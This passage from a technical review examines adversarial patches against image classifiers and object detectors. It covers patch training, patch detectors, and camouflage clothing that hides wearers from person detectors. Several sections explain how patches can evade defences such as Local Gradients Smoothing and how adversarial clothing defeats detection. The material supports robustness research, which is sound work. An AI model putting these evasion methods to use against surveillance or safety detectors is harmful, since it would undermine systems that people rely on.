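score(y) = Σ_i max( log p(f_i | y, i), log p(f_i | occluder) )

where f_i is the feature at position i. Suppose that the model for "car" expects a wheel at some position and gives a visible wheel a log-probability of −1. A patch now replaces the wheel, and the car model gives the new feature −10. Without an occluder model, "car" would lose 9 points. If the occluder model gives the new feature −4, the network uses that value instead and "car" loses only 3.

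The occluder model needs no information about what adversarial patches look like. It takes over wherever the features fit the object badly, so the design discounts those positions, which sometimes include harmless background. A patch can still add evidence for a wrong class by producing features typical of that class at that position. But each position can add only a limited amount, because the features have a fixed length and the probability formula has a maximum.

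Cosgrove and colleagues compared a CompNet with an ordinary VGG16 and with a VGG16 that they had patch-trained using Rao and colleagues' code. They tested the networks against two attacks on PASCAL3D+, a collection of object photographs common in occlusion research. One attack cuts pieces from a prepared dictionary of textures and learns where to paste them. The other, Sparse-RS, changes the pixels and position of a patch by random search. In both, the attacker can see the network's outputs but not its weights. The table shows the percentage of originally correct images that each attack caused the network to misclassify, with patches covering at most 10% of the image in total.

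| Attack | Ordinary VGG16 | Patch-trained VGG16 | CompNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures, one patch | 91.6 | 34.2 | 7.8 |
| Textures, four patches | 95.4 | 79.5 | 24.9 |
| Textures, eight patches | 94.1 | 95.7 | 49.2 |
| Sparse-RS, one patch | 99.6 | 75.4 | 18.0 |

The CompNet had never trained on an adversarial patch, yet it resisted every attack better than the patch-trained network. The patch-trained network was trained on single squares, and it lost its entire advantage over the ordinary network when the same area was split into eight patches. Several small patches can cover several important parts of an object, so even a model that handles occlusion well should do somewhat worse, as the CompNet did. But the loss of the entire advantage suggests that the patch-trained network had learned something narrower than how to handle occlusion.

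The CompNet's lead should be treated cautiously because nobody in this study attacked it with access to its weights and gradients, which is the much harder test that Rao and colleagues used. The lead was also smaller on traffic signs, where a plain CompNet recognised only 61.7% of clean images because it confused similar signs. Cosgrove and colleagues raised clean accuracy to 93.0% by adjusting its features and combining it with an ordinary network. Sparse-RS then succeeded on 75.8% of images, only slightly less than the 79.4% for the patch-trained VGG16.

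### Damaged tiles and adversarial tiles

Coping well with natural damage doesn't necessarily protect a model against adversarial patches. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that vision transformers coped better than convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet and VGG16) with naturally corrupted image tiles, but worse with adversarial ones. A corrupted tile isn't quite the same as a leaf or a hand in front of the object, but both remove information without adding evidence chosen to mislead.

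The likely cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each tile contributes to the next stage of processing. According to *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), attention can effectively ignore natural corruption, but an attacker can easily steer it towards an adversarial patch. The weight of tile i is

w_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

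where s_i is a score that the network computes for the tile and T is a constant called the temperature, normally 1 in this notation. Take an image with 196 tiles and suppose that an attacker pushes the score of one tile to 8 while all the others stay at 0. That tile then gets 94% of the total weight. With T = 2 it gets only 22%. The remedy proposed in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* uses temperature scaling. Like other ways of bounding local influence, it works without recognising the patch.

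This weakness of transformers depends on the adversarial patches lining up exactly with the tiles. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that a shift of a single pixel could dramatically reduce their success. A printed sticker will rarely line up that well, so the paper looks for patches that don't need to be aligned.

Transferred patches reverse the ranking. *The Unseen Adversaries* reports tests with the ten patches from *ImageNet-Patch*. Average accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.7% for the transformer ViT-B/16 and from 82.7% to 60.9% for the convolutional network ResNet-50. The transformer looks much more robust here, but perhaps only because the patches were all made for convolutional networks and transfer poorly to it. None of the networks in these comparisons was trained on adversarial patches.

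### Photographs that mislead

Unaltered images of real objects can also mislead a classifier. In a copy/paste attack, the attacker pastes one natural image into another to get a label that fits neither. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) pasted a traffic light into a photograph that a ResNet-50 had labelled "bee" with 55% confidence, and the label changed to "fly" with 97% confidence. The label "traffic light" would have been defensible, since the edited picture contained one.

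The team used an image generator to make patches that caused the model to classify bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles, which gave the team the idea of trying a traffic light. The result shows that some natural objects can mislead a model, but not how common such objects are, because the team designed the attacks by hand and displayed the images on which they worked best.

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated the search for natural images that work as adversarial patches and counted the successes. For each pair of classes, the program makes synthetic patches that cause the network, a ResNet-18, to mistake one class for the other. From about 265,000 natural images, it picks the 300 whose internal features in the network are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. It leaves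 out any image for which the target class is among the network's top ten predictions, so that the attack doesn't simply paste in a picture of that class. It then tries the 300 at random positions on 50 photographs and keeps the best ten. Each pasted image covers about 15% of the photograph.

Between classes that the network already tended to confuse, 6.9% of the 50,000 selected images worked at least half the time. Pieces cut from photographs of the target class did so in 10.4% of cases. Some of the successful combinations make sense in hindsight. For example, pictures of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, presumably because its training photographs showed many cats in boxes.

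Such attacks were much harder between unrelated classes. The team tried to get ten kinds of clothing classified as ten traffic-related objects, such as a street sign or a fire engine. Only one of the 1,000 selected natural images worked at least half the time, although the synthetic patches usually did. About half of the natural images worked on at least one photograph.

If even a search through a quarter of a million pictures rarely finds one that reliably makes a model mistake a coat for a fire engine, then a handful of real coverings, such as leaves and hands, will almost never contain strong false evidence. A model can pass a test with such coverings and still be very vulnerable to optimised patches. The few natural images that do mislead a network would make a more informative test, because they look like ordinary photographs, and a model that discounts only patch-like texture should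 give them full weight. Casper and colleagues trained some classifiers on generator-made patches in their 2021 work, but they tested them on more patches of the same kind and not on pasted photographs.

### Patch-trained models and ordinary coverings

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a patch-trained model on leaves, hands, harmless stickers, dirt or a standard occlusion benchmark. The closest is the random-noise test by Lee and colleagues, who describe it as a test of general occlusion. The older studies lack such a test too. Cosgrove and colleagues had a patch-trained network and a dataset widely used in occlusion research, but tested the network only on clean images and under attack.

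Robustness to patches implies some robustness to harmless coverings. An attacker who can fill a square with anything can also fill it with noise or plain grey, so a model that withstands the worst possible content must withstand these too. In the experiments by Rao and colleagues, each of the 33 attempts on an image starts with a square of random noise, and the algorithm keeps the most harmful content it finds. If a patch-trained network withstands all 33 attempts, it has almost certainly withstood the 33 squares of noise too.

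But this reasoning covers only squares of the same size in the same positions, not a leaf over the middle of a traffic sign or a hand that hides a third of it. It also depends on how good the search is. The search starts from noise, so every attack tests noise, but it may never try anything close to a flat grey square or a picture of a leaf. Rao and colleagues have published their code, so it would take fairly little work to retrain their networks and test them with grey squares and photographs of leaves, including in the central area that their patches always avoided.

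## How training can reward recognising the patch

In theory, patch adversarial training can't leave a model with a patch-texture shortcut. If a model discounted noisy regions but a smooth patch still fooled it, the inner maximisation would return that smooth patch or one with a higher loss, because it is over all possible patch contents. The training step would then lower the loss on that patch. Training would keep correcting the model as long as any patch, whatever it looked like, could still fool it.

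*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes the general form of this argument for faint changes to the whole image. If the inner maximum, which is the highest loss an allowed change can cause, is close to zero for an image, no allowed attack can fool the model on that image. With patches, the attacker may put any content in any allowed position, so a model that reached a worst-case loss near zero would be occlusion invariant for those positions, at least on its training images.

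The argument assumes that the search finds the worst patch each time and that training continues until the loss is almost zero. In practice, the search runs for at most a few dozen gradient steps, and training doesn't correct the model's errors on patches the search misses.

### How a search can miss the worst patch

Mądry and colleagues had some grounds for trusting short searches. For each of several images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the image, and it ended at nearly the same loss every time. But those starting points were all faint variations of the same image. A patch search can start from noise, a flat colour or a photograph of a dog, which are much further apart. In the experiments by Rao and colleagues, searches with more steps and restarts kept finding more damaging patches.

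*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a small example of how a failed search for the worst input affects training. A network with a single weight θ turns an input x into max(θx, 0). The correct output is 0, the loss is the square of the actual output, and the attacker may choose any x between −1 and 1. With θ = 1, the worst input is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and a training step would reduce θ. But a gradient search that lands on x = 0 stops there, because the loss is flat. The loss at x = 0 is zero for every θ, so training on that input changes nothing and the network stays vulnerable.

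A patch-texture shortcut could stop a search in much the same way. If a classifier gives noisy regions no weight, a small change to one pixel of a noisy patch leaves the patch noisy, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. A search that starts from noise then has no gradient to lead it to a smooth patch that would fool the classifier. A real network would probably discount noise only partly, so the search would keep moving, but not necessarily towards smooth patches.

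The clean images in each batch may also reward recognising the patch over limiting how much each region can contribute. Suppose one region of a clean image shows a small bird and contributes +5 to the correct answer, while the other fifteen regions contribute −0.2 each. The total is 5 − 3 = 2, and the answer is right. Capping each region's contribution at 2 would reduce the total to 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer would be wrong. A model that discounts only noisy regions keeps the full +5. If all the training patches are noisy, this model can do as well on them as the capped model and better on the clean images.

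### Patches that start as noise

The most direct evidence comes from Metzen and colleagues, who trained classifiers on Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes) against universal patches covering 14% of the image. Their method keeps a stock of 1,000 patches. For each training image, it draws five patches from the stock, picks the most harmful, strengthens it with five gradient steps and trains the classifier on the result. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the strengthened one, so the stock changes along with the model.

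The 1,000 patches began as random noise in one version and as shrunken training images in another, with the rest of the method unchanged. The team then attacked each finished classifier with new patches, found through searches of 2,500 steps. They tried many settings for each search and counted the most harmful result. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. For the smooth patches, a filter removed fine detail throughout the search.

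| Training | No patch | New patches started from noise | New patches started from pictures | New smooth patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 55 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| One evolving patch, started from noise | 49 | 41 | 9 | 15 |
| Stock of 1,000, started from noise | 58 | 56 | 32 | 26 |
| Stock of 1,000, started from pictures | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 |

Both classifiers in the last two rows would have seemed robust if every test attack had started from noise, yet one of them lost more than half its accuracy to smooth patches. Either kind of start can lead to any patch content, so in principle both classifiers had trained against the same set of possible patches, but in practice the starting point determined which weaknesses were exposed in training.

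A patch-texture shortcut would produce this result, but the classifier may instead have learned to misdirect patch searches that start from noise, without recognising noise itself. Adding fine noise to a smooth patch that works could distinguish these explanations. If the classifier discounts noisy regions, the added noise should weaken the patch much more against this classifier than against an ordinary one.

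Searches can miss harmful patches. Metzen and colleagues also ran attacks that started from patches saved earlier in training. A version of their method with only one gradient step per image kept 53% to 55% accuracy against the attacks in the table, but 46% against these.

Very short searches also leave the training patches close to plain noise. Metzen and colleagues compared their method with ordinary patch training that starts each patch from fresh noise and changes it in five steps. They drew the step size at random between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, so half the steps were smaller than about 0.003, and five of those could move a pixel by at most about 1.6% of the brightness range. The resulting classifier kept 6% accuracy against new patches started from noise, hardly more than the 3% an ordinary classifier kept. Larger steps alone didn't solve the problem. A related method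 that shares one patch across a batch kept 7% with steps of 0.2, which are large enough to reach any pixel value in five steps.

### Attacks that give away the answer

Training can go wrong in a stranger way, in which the attack ends up helping the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, discovered this with faint changes to whole images. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes the whole image in a single signed gradient step of size ε:

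x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

After training on such images from ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 got 76.6% of clean test images right and 88.7% of attacked ones (ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255).

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. The attack uses the true label to compute its changes, so the changes contain information about the label. A single-step attack makes simple, predictable changes, and the researchers believe the classifier learned to recognise them. They count a label as leaked if the classifier is right about an image attacked using the true label but wrong about the same image when the attack doesn't use that label.

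The effect vanished with many-step attacks, and with a one-step attack that targets the class the model gives the lowest probability and so doesn't need the true label. With that one-step attack in both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. But this robustness was also narrow. Against a many-step attack with ε = 16, a classifier trained on one-step attacks had 1.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary one.

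Reading the label may not be the whole explanation, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on attacked images even when the attack didn't use true labels. It suggests that after training, a single attack step can lower the loss. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) similarly argues that a model can satisfy the training objective by making the training attack weak. One-step attacks on models trained this way did become weaker, producing images that even undefended models classified easily.

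None of these experiments used patches. Patch training with 25 steps is probably less prone to label leaking, because a longer search gives more varied results. But a tester could easily overlook label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues consider an attack defective if a model is more accurate with it than without it. Robust error can't reveal this, because it includes the ordinary errors and so never falls below the ordinary error rate, however much the patches help the model.

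With object detectors, the position and size of a patch can reveal the box the detector is meant to predict. Suppose that training always puts the patch in the middle of a person's box and makes it a fifth as wide as the box. The detector could then predict the box's centre and width from the patch alone, since a patch 20 pixels wide would always mean a box 100 pixels wide, so training would directly reward recognising the patch. Li and colleagues warn of this leak and place their patches at random within the box, though they don't measure how much a detector would learn from a fixed position. The side of their patches is still proportional to the box's diagonal, so the patch's size remains a clue to the size of the box. A simple test for such leaks would be to put patches on empty background and count the objects the detector reports there.

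### Fifty patches from one procedure

Lee and colleagues optimised a stock of patches once and then trained on it. Their method, Incremental Patch Generation, is meant to produce varied patches quickly. It optimises a patch on about 550 random images for 200 rounds, saves it, then draws new images and continues from the same patch. This gave 25 patches in 113 hours, whereas the usual method, which uses all available images for each patch, needed 49 hours for one. Lee and colleagues found that their patches' effects on the detector's internal features varied more than those of patches made in the usual way, although patches that continue from one another may have a lot in common.

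Lee and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with half of the images clean and half carrying one of 50 such patches. They report 2,345 training images for the 50 patches, which could mean 2,345 in total or 2,345 for each patch. It is probably 2,345 for each, because they give 20% of the training data as 23,453 images, so the full set has about 117,265, and a fiftieth of that is 2,345. If so, almost every training photograph also appeared with a patch.

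The table gives the full results as the attack success rate (the share of missed objects) and the mean average precision over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

| Test | Missed, ordinary detector | Missed, patch-trained | Precision, ordinary detector | Precision, patch-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | – | 0.470 | 0.468 |
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% | 0.348 | about 0.75 |
| The 50 training patches | 62.1% | 16.2% | 0.263 | 0.755 |
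| New patches optimised against the patch-trained detector | – | 58.8% | – | 0.300 |

The precision of 0.755 is implausibly high for patched images, and the recall figures have the same problem. On clean images the patch-trained detector found 60.8% of objects and so missed 39%, but with patches it missed only 16%. (The two tests may have used different confidence thresholds, which would affect this comparison but not the one between precision scores.)

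The most likely explanation is still that the test reused training images. Lee and colleagues report using COCO's validation images to assess training, but they don't say clearly which images carried the patches in this test. Reusing training photographs should have helped both detectors, because the ordinary one had also trained on COCO, but only the patch-trained detector had seen those photographs with these patches on.

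A leak through the patch's position seems less likely to be the main cause. The detector could use the position to find an object, but hardly to work out which of COCO's 80 kinds of object it is, and Lee and colleagues attached the patches at random. Measuring precision on the same images without patches would show whether the images were responsible.

This uncertainty also affects the gap between the 16.2% miss rate on the training patches and the 58.8% on new ones. If the test with new patches used other images, part of the gap comes from the images. It is safer to compare the two detectors, each tested on patches optimised against it. The ordinary one missed 62.1% of objects and the patch-trained one 58.8%.

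Lee and colleagues take the 35-point drop with random noise as evidence of robustness to occlusion in general. They also count the small gains on new patches (about 3 points in attack success rate, 3.7 in precision and 5 in recall) as an improvement in the detector's inherent robustness, achieved with almost no loss of performance on clean images.

Memorisation better explains the results on patches. A detector that had learned to discount the general look of these patches should have gained more than 3 points against new ones made by the same procedure, unless the new search found patches that look different. Without repeated training runs, a 3-point gain is too small to conclude much from.

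### Why noise cannot separate the accounts

Several explanations fit the improvement on random noise, although it looks like the best evidence for occlusion invariance because nobody had optimised the noise to fool the detector. Lee and colleagues point out that their patches started as random noise. If traces of it remain in the finished patches, a detector that has learned to discount patch-like texture will discount plain noise as well. A detector that copes with any covering would also improve on noise, and so would one that limits local influence. A detector that has memorised particular patches might improve too, if it has memorised the grain they share.

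A grey square of the same size would be a more informative test, because it has no noisy texture to recognise. The noise squares were large enough to make the ordinary detector miss 52.5% of objects, and optimising the patches added only 9.6 points, for a miss rate of 62.1%. Large grey squares would probably also cause enough errors to leave room for training to improve the results, unlike the small squares in many classifier tests.

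### A detector with a class for patches

Some developers deliberately reward recognition. *Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) adds a "patch" class to the YOLOv2 detector. YOLOv2 describes each candidate box with five numbers for position, size and confidence, plus one for each class. With the 20 classes of the Pascal VOC dataset, that makes 25 numbers, and the modified version, Ad-YOLO, has 26. Only the output layer's structure changes. When a training image shows a person wearing a patch, the correct output contains both the person's box and a box labelled "patch".

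Ad-YOLO is therefore designed to recognise patches, but recognition may not be what helps it find people. Nothing in the design makes the network discount a region once it has labelled it a patch. Ji and colleagues even show an example in which Ad-YOLO missed a patch that overlapped another person and still detected the people. Training on many images of people with patches on their chests may have been enough for it to detect them. To find out, one would have to train the same network on the same patches without the extra class.

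Ji and colleagues compare Ad-YOLO with three patch-trained detectors, but those three were intermediate products of making the patches, so they hadn't trained on the same collection of patches as Ad-YOLO. Under new attacks, Ad-YOLO's average precision for people was 80.3%, compared with 56% to 62% for those three and 33.9% for plain YOLOv2. In a later comparison by Li and colleagues, however, Ad-YOLO did hardly better than an undefended detector.

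The way Ad-YOLO's developers made their patches also limits what their test on unfamiliar patches can show. They attacked four detectors, five times each from different starting values, and saved the patch at ten points in each of the 20 searches. Of these 200 patches, 160 went into training and 40 into testing. They report that patches made against the same detector differ relatively little, even from different starting values, so the 40 test patches closely resembled the training patches. Ad-YOLO's precision for people in new photographs was almost the same with both sets of patches (77.8% and 78.7%), but this is little evidence of how it would handle patches from another source.

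### Learning one patch and meeting nine others

*The Unseen Adversaries* measured how well patch detectors' ability to recognise one patch carries over to others. These detectors just decide whether an image contains a patch, so the results apply only indirectly to patch-trained models.

The experiment used the ten patches from *ImageNet-Patch*. For each patch, there were 2,000 patched and 2,000 clean images from ImageNet, and the same numbers from COCO. Two existing networks, VGG16 and a vision transformer, turned the images into features. For each patch, a simple classifier learned from these features to separate clean images from images with that patch. It trained on 60% of the images and was tested on the rest, first with the same patch and then with the other nine.

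On the patch used in training, the best detector averaged 99.3% accuracy on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. It used VGG16 and AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple decision rules. On the other nine patches, the best averages were 79.9% and 76.9%, from the transformer with a linear classifier. AdaBoost was among the methods that lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar patches, so choosing a detector by its score on known patches would have meant choosing one of the worst for new ones.

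The choice of training patch also mattered. A linear classifier trained on one of the patches, using VGG16 features, recognised that patch with 99% accuracy but averaged only 59% on the other nine in COCO and 57% in ImageNet. Guessing would give 50% if clean and patched images were equally common. Common ways of varying the training images, such as blanking out squares or changing colours, made little difference for the transformer.

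The near-perfect scores on familiar patches suggest that recognising the patch is an easy shortcut to learn. The features of ready-made networks already contained enough information for a simple classifier to spot a known patch, so patch training wouldn't have to create that ability. A patch-trained model would still have to locate the patch and reduce its influence, which this experiment didn't test.

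The scores on unfamiliar patches suggest that the ten patches share some features, but that a classifier trained on only one of them often learns details specific to that patch. The ten were fairly similar, since Pintor and colleagues optimised them all against the same three classifiers and changed only the target label. Patches made differently could well be harder to recognise.

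## High-frequency texture and smooth patches

Leaving out the fine noise can make a patch look unfamiliar. If a patch-trained model recognises patches by their texture, a strong enough patch of broad, slowly changing colours should fool it. Testing this requires a measure of how smooth a patch is.

### Measuring smoothness

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a 4 × 4 pixel patch with a checkerboard of 0s and 1s has an average brightness of 0.5. So does a patch of the same size in which every row is a ramp of 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1.

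Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, give the usual formula as

TV = Σ_{i,j} √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² )

where p_{i,j} is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j. The Fourier spectrum instead shows how much energy lies in slow and fast waves. Entropy depends on how many different brightness values occur and how evenly:

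H = −Σ_k q_k log₂ q_k

where q_k is the share of pixels with value k. The table compares the two patches. It counts a missing neighbour at the border as no difference, and leaves average brightness out of the spectrum.

| Measure | Checkerboard | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 18.7 | 4.0 |
| Energy in the fastest wave (one cycle every two pixels) | 100% | 20% |
| Entropy | 1 bit | 2 bits |
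| Result of shrinking to 2 × 2 pixels | uniform grey (0.5) | columns of 1/6 and 5/6 |

Entropy ranks the two patches in the opposite order, because the ramp has four brightness values and the checkerboard has only two. Shuffling the ramp's pixels would make it look noisy without changing its entropy. Some patch detectors compute entropy in small windows across the image (local entropy). *NAPGuard*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, mentions one called Jedi. Such a detector could flag a smooth patch with many shades that a detector based on sharp edges would miss.

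### Why pixel searches produce fine noise

Naseer and colleagues built their filter on the observation that patches contain concentrated fine noise, but they don't explain where the noise comes from. It probably arises because nothing in the search keeps neighbouring pixels similar. If two neighbours have gradients of opposite sign, ten steps of 0.02 push them 0.4 apart. The search also has no mechanism for removing the starting noise where it neither helps nor hurts the attack.

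Fine patterns also far outnumber broad ones. In a square patch, only a sixteenth of all waves vary at less than a quarter of the maximum rate in both directions. A search that is not biased towards any of them will therefore put most of its energy into finer ones. Experiments by Yin and colleagues with filtered photographs showed that fine patterns do influence networks.

Real-world attacks favour smoother patches. The last row of the table shows why distance matters: when the image of a patch shrinks, the checkerboard vanishes and the ramp keeps two thirds of its contrast. Materials are another limit. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, a study of attacks on face recognition, note that attackers can't print pixel-sized detail on coarse materials such as the cloth of a face mask. Many attackers therefore add a total-variation penalty, so that the search minimises

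(detector's confidence) + α · TV

where a larger α gives a smoother patch.

Lei and colleagues tried to favour low frequencies directly by learning a weight for each frequency in the patch while also adjusting its pixels. When they used the weights only in the first seven rounds through the training images, the attack success rate against the detector YOLOv3 rose from 83.0% to 87.2% on small figures and stayed at about 97% on large ones. When they used the weights throughout, success on small figures fell to 77.7%, which they put down to suppressing too much of the patch's frequency content.

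### Whether the fine detail does the damage

Blurring an attacked image can show whether a patch's noisy texture is what fools the model. Naseer and colleagues tried this with patches covering about 2% of the image, the same ones they used in the main test of their filter. Blurring raised the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 on the attacked images from 11% to 59.5%, close to its accuracy of 61.8% on blurred clean images. Nearly all the damage from these patches therefore depended on fine detail.

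But the attacker had not planned for the blur. In another test, on 1,000 images, the team optimised patches with a median filter in place, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. These patches succeeded on 75% of images, compared with 88% when there was no filter. So an attacker who optimises patches with a smoothing filter in place can find ones that mostly survive it.

Patches for hiding people seem to depend less on fine detail. Lei and colleagues saved a standard one as a JPEG file, which discards some high frequencies, and its success rate fell only from 91.2% to 83.6%. (YOLOv3 missed 17.8% of people with no patch.) The search that made this patch included a total-variation penalty and shrank the patch to fit people of different sizes, so it favoured patterns that survive a loss of detail.

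### How a smooth patch gets through Local Gradients Smoothing

Local Gradients Smoothing, the filter by Naseer and colleagues, dims noisy blocks of an image. It first measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and scales the results into a map g, where the sharpest change in the image is 1 and the weakest is 0. It then sets g to zero in every 15 × 15 block whose average is 0.1 or less. Finally, it multiplies each pixel of the image by 1 − λg, where λ is 2.3 in the strongest version and λg can't exceed 1.

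With λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.3 keeps 31% of its brightness, and one with g above about 0.43 turns black. The filter therefore mostly darkens noisy regions rather than smoothing them. When the toaster patch covered about 10% of the image, the filter raised accuracy from 0% to 90.5% on 1,000 images that had fooled the classifier.

A smoothness term in the attack would help the patch stay below the filter's threshold of 0.1. Suppose that a patch 42 pixels wide runs evenly from black to white, and that the sharpest edge in the image is a jump from 0 to 1. The value of g inside the patch is then about 1/42, or 0.024, far below the threshold, so the filter leaves the patch unchanged. The filter may also miss the patch's border, because a straight edge crosses at most 15 of the 225 pixels in a block, which adds no more than 0.067 to the average and keeps the total just under 0.1. A corner could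 exceed the threshold. This calculation shows only that a smooth patch can get through the filter. The smoothness term might also make the patch too weak to fool the classifier.

Chiang and colleagues broke the filter with an attack that had no smoothness term and computed gradients through the filter itself. Accuracy was 14% with patches covering 2% of the image and 3% with patches covering about 4%. Naseer and colleagues had also tried an adaptive attack, but it ignored the filter when computing gradients and succeeded on only 18% of images. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes the filter, accurately, as the most resistant of its kind to this weaker attack, but that result is little evidence of how well the filter resists a stronger one.

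### NAPGuard and the contrast in sharpness

NAPGuard is a detector that draws boxes around suspected patches in an image and identifies nothing else in the scene. Its developers started with YOLOv5, reduced its classes to one, "patch", and trained it on images with patches from eight attack methods. Like Naseer and colleagues, they assume that the harmful features of a patch lie mainly at high frequencies.

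During training, NAPGuard makes a sharpened copy of each image x:

G(x) = x − ∇²x

Here ∇² is the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. In a row of pixels with values 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, sharpening changes the two middle values to 0.2 and 0.8, so the step between them grows from 0.2 to 0.6. The network learns to find the patch in both the original image and the sharpened copy, and an extra loss term penalises differences between its internal features for the two. Sharpening gives the whole scene more fine detail, so the patch stands out less from its surroundings, and a network that found patches only by their unusual sharpness would do badly on the copies.

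When NAPGuard is in use, a second step filters out the high frequencies, marks the areas where the filtered image exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations, and slightly blurs those areas in the original image. This is meant to suppress natural-looking content, but the formula marks only unusually bright areas.

Nearly all the benefit came from training with the sharpened copies. On a mixture of all the test patches, a YOLOv5 located patches with an AP50 of 76.8% with neither step, 91.9% with only the sharpened copies, 77.2% with only the blurring step and 92.2% with both. The plain network may have relied too heavily on the contrast in sharpness between patch and scene. But sharpened copies also make the training images more varied, which might explain part of the gain. Training with blurred or recoloured copies would help to separate the two effects.

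Wu, Wang and colleagues also tested Local Gradients Smoothing as a way of locating patches, and its AP50 was between 3% and 13% for every attack method. It also marked many areas that contained no patch, so these low scores aren't good evidence that smooth patches evade it.

Their own measurements suggest that not all adversarial patches have a high-frequency look. Images with a conventional adversarial patch differed from clean images more at high frequencies than at low ones. Images with naturalistic patches, which were also made to fool detectors, had high frequencies similar to those of clean images. Zheng and colleagues likewise conclude from their benchmark that frequency doesn't explain why naturalistic patches evade defences. NAPGuard only detects patches, so its results are indirect evidence about patch-trained models. They suggest that a network trained on patches can learn to depend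 on sharpness, and that changing the training images can reduce this dependence.

### Camouflage clothing

Attackers can also restrict their patterns from the start. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvCaT, a camouflage pattern for T-shirts and trousers that hides the wearer from person detectors. The search starts with a short list of colours and scatters control points over the cloth, each with one of those colours. If every pixel took the colour of the nearest point, the cloth would be divided into polygons, forming a Voronoi diagram.

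A gradient search can't work with this rule directly, because a pixel's colour either stays the same or changes abruptly when a point moves. Hu and colleagues therefore give each colour i a probability at position x:

p_i(x) = w_i(x) / Σ_k w_k(x), where w_i(x) = Σ_j exp(−‖x − b_ij‖ / α)

Here b_ij is the position of the j-th control point of colour i, and α sets how gradually one colour changes to another. With α = 1, a pixel at distance 1 from a green point and 3 from a brown one is green with probability 88%. With α = 0.5, this rises to 98%. Another approximation, Gumbel-softmax, gives each pixel almost exactly one colour while allowing gradients to pass. The search moves the points to lower the detector's confidence that a person is present, and a penalty keeps points of the same colour apart so the polygons don't become too small.

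In simulation, AdvCaT hid people from the detector Faster R-CNN in 99.4% of cases, while random camouflage did so in 0.9%. On real clothes, the rates were 85.9% for AdvCaT and 0% for random camouflage. Random camouflage covers just as much of the body, so the effect came from AdvCaT's optimised arrangement of the colours.

AdvCaT is coarse, but it isn't smooth the way the ramp is. It imitates digital camouflage, which is made of small rectangles whose sharp edges contain high frequencies. Hu and colleagues also let the search influence the random numbers that help decide each pixel's colour. The more influence the search had, the better the attack worked and the less the pattern looked like camouflage, so freedom at a fine scale still seems to help the attacker. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) removes that freedom by fixing the colours and optimising only the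 positions of the points. Its patterns still reduce person detections across a range of modern detectors.

Coarse patterns don't automatically survive distance either. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, compared several kinds of clothing in simulation. At 3 metres, AdvCaT hid the wearer in 65% of images and random camouflage in 17%. At 9 metres the figures were 29% and 32%, so AdvCaT had lost its whole advantage. Their own pattern, which arranges small optimised tiles in a grid, fell from 96% to 61%. (They had optimised it in the same kind of simulation, which may have helped it.)

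These tests all used ordinary detectors. Li and colleagues tested AdvCaT on detectors trained against patches, but those detectors were trained differently from usual in several ways. Clothing also covers far more of a person than most training patches do, so if a patch-trained detector fails against it, the cause could be the area covered as much as the coarse pattern.

### Single colours and shadows

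The simplest smooth patch is a single colour. The total variation inside it is zero, and the attacker can choose only its colour, size and position. According to Cosgrove and colleagues, the earliest work on adversarial patches used single-colour patches and found that they could fool networks when placed at random positions. Apart from its edges, such a patch has no texture that a model could use as a shortcut for recognising patches. It can also add little false evidence, so when it fools a network, it may do so mostly by hiding something important.

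A shadow hides even less. Hu and colleagues cite a shadow attack among the physical attacks on image classifiers. In the simplest case, a shadow multiplies every brightness in a region by the same factor. If the factor is one half, neighbouring pixels of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.4 and 0.1, so the brighter one is still four times as bright. The surface keeps its own texture and gains one new edge. The patch formula covers shadows because the content δ can be a darkened copy of whatever was there before. A model that is occlusion invariant for a given region must therefore also resist any shadow within it, but learning to discount noisy patches would not necessarily make a model resist shadows.

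### A coarse face mask against patch-trained networks

*FACESEC* tests a coarse pattern on patch-trained models. Tong and colleagues took five face-recognition networks, each trained to tell 100 people apart, and retrained them with Defense against Occlusion Attacks, the method that optimises a rectangle where a grey box does most harm. They then attacked the networks by digitally adding spectacle frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask.

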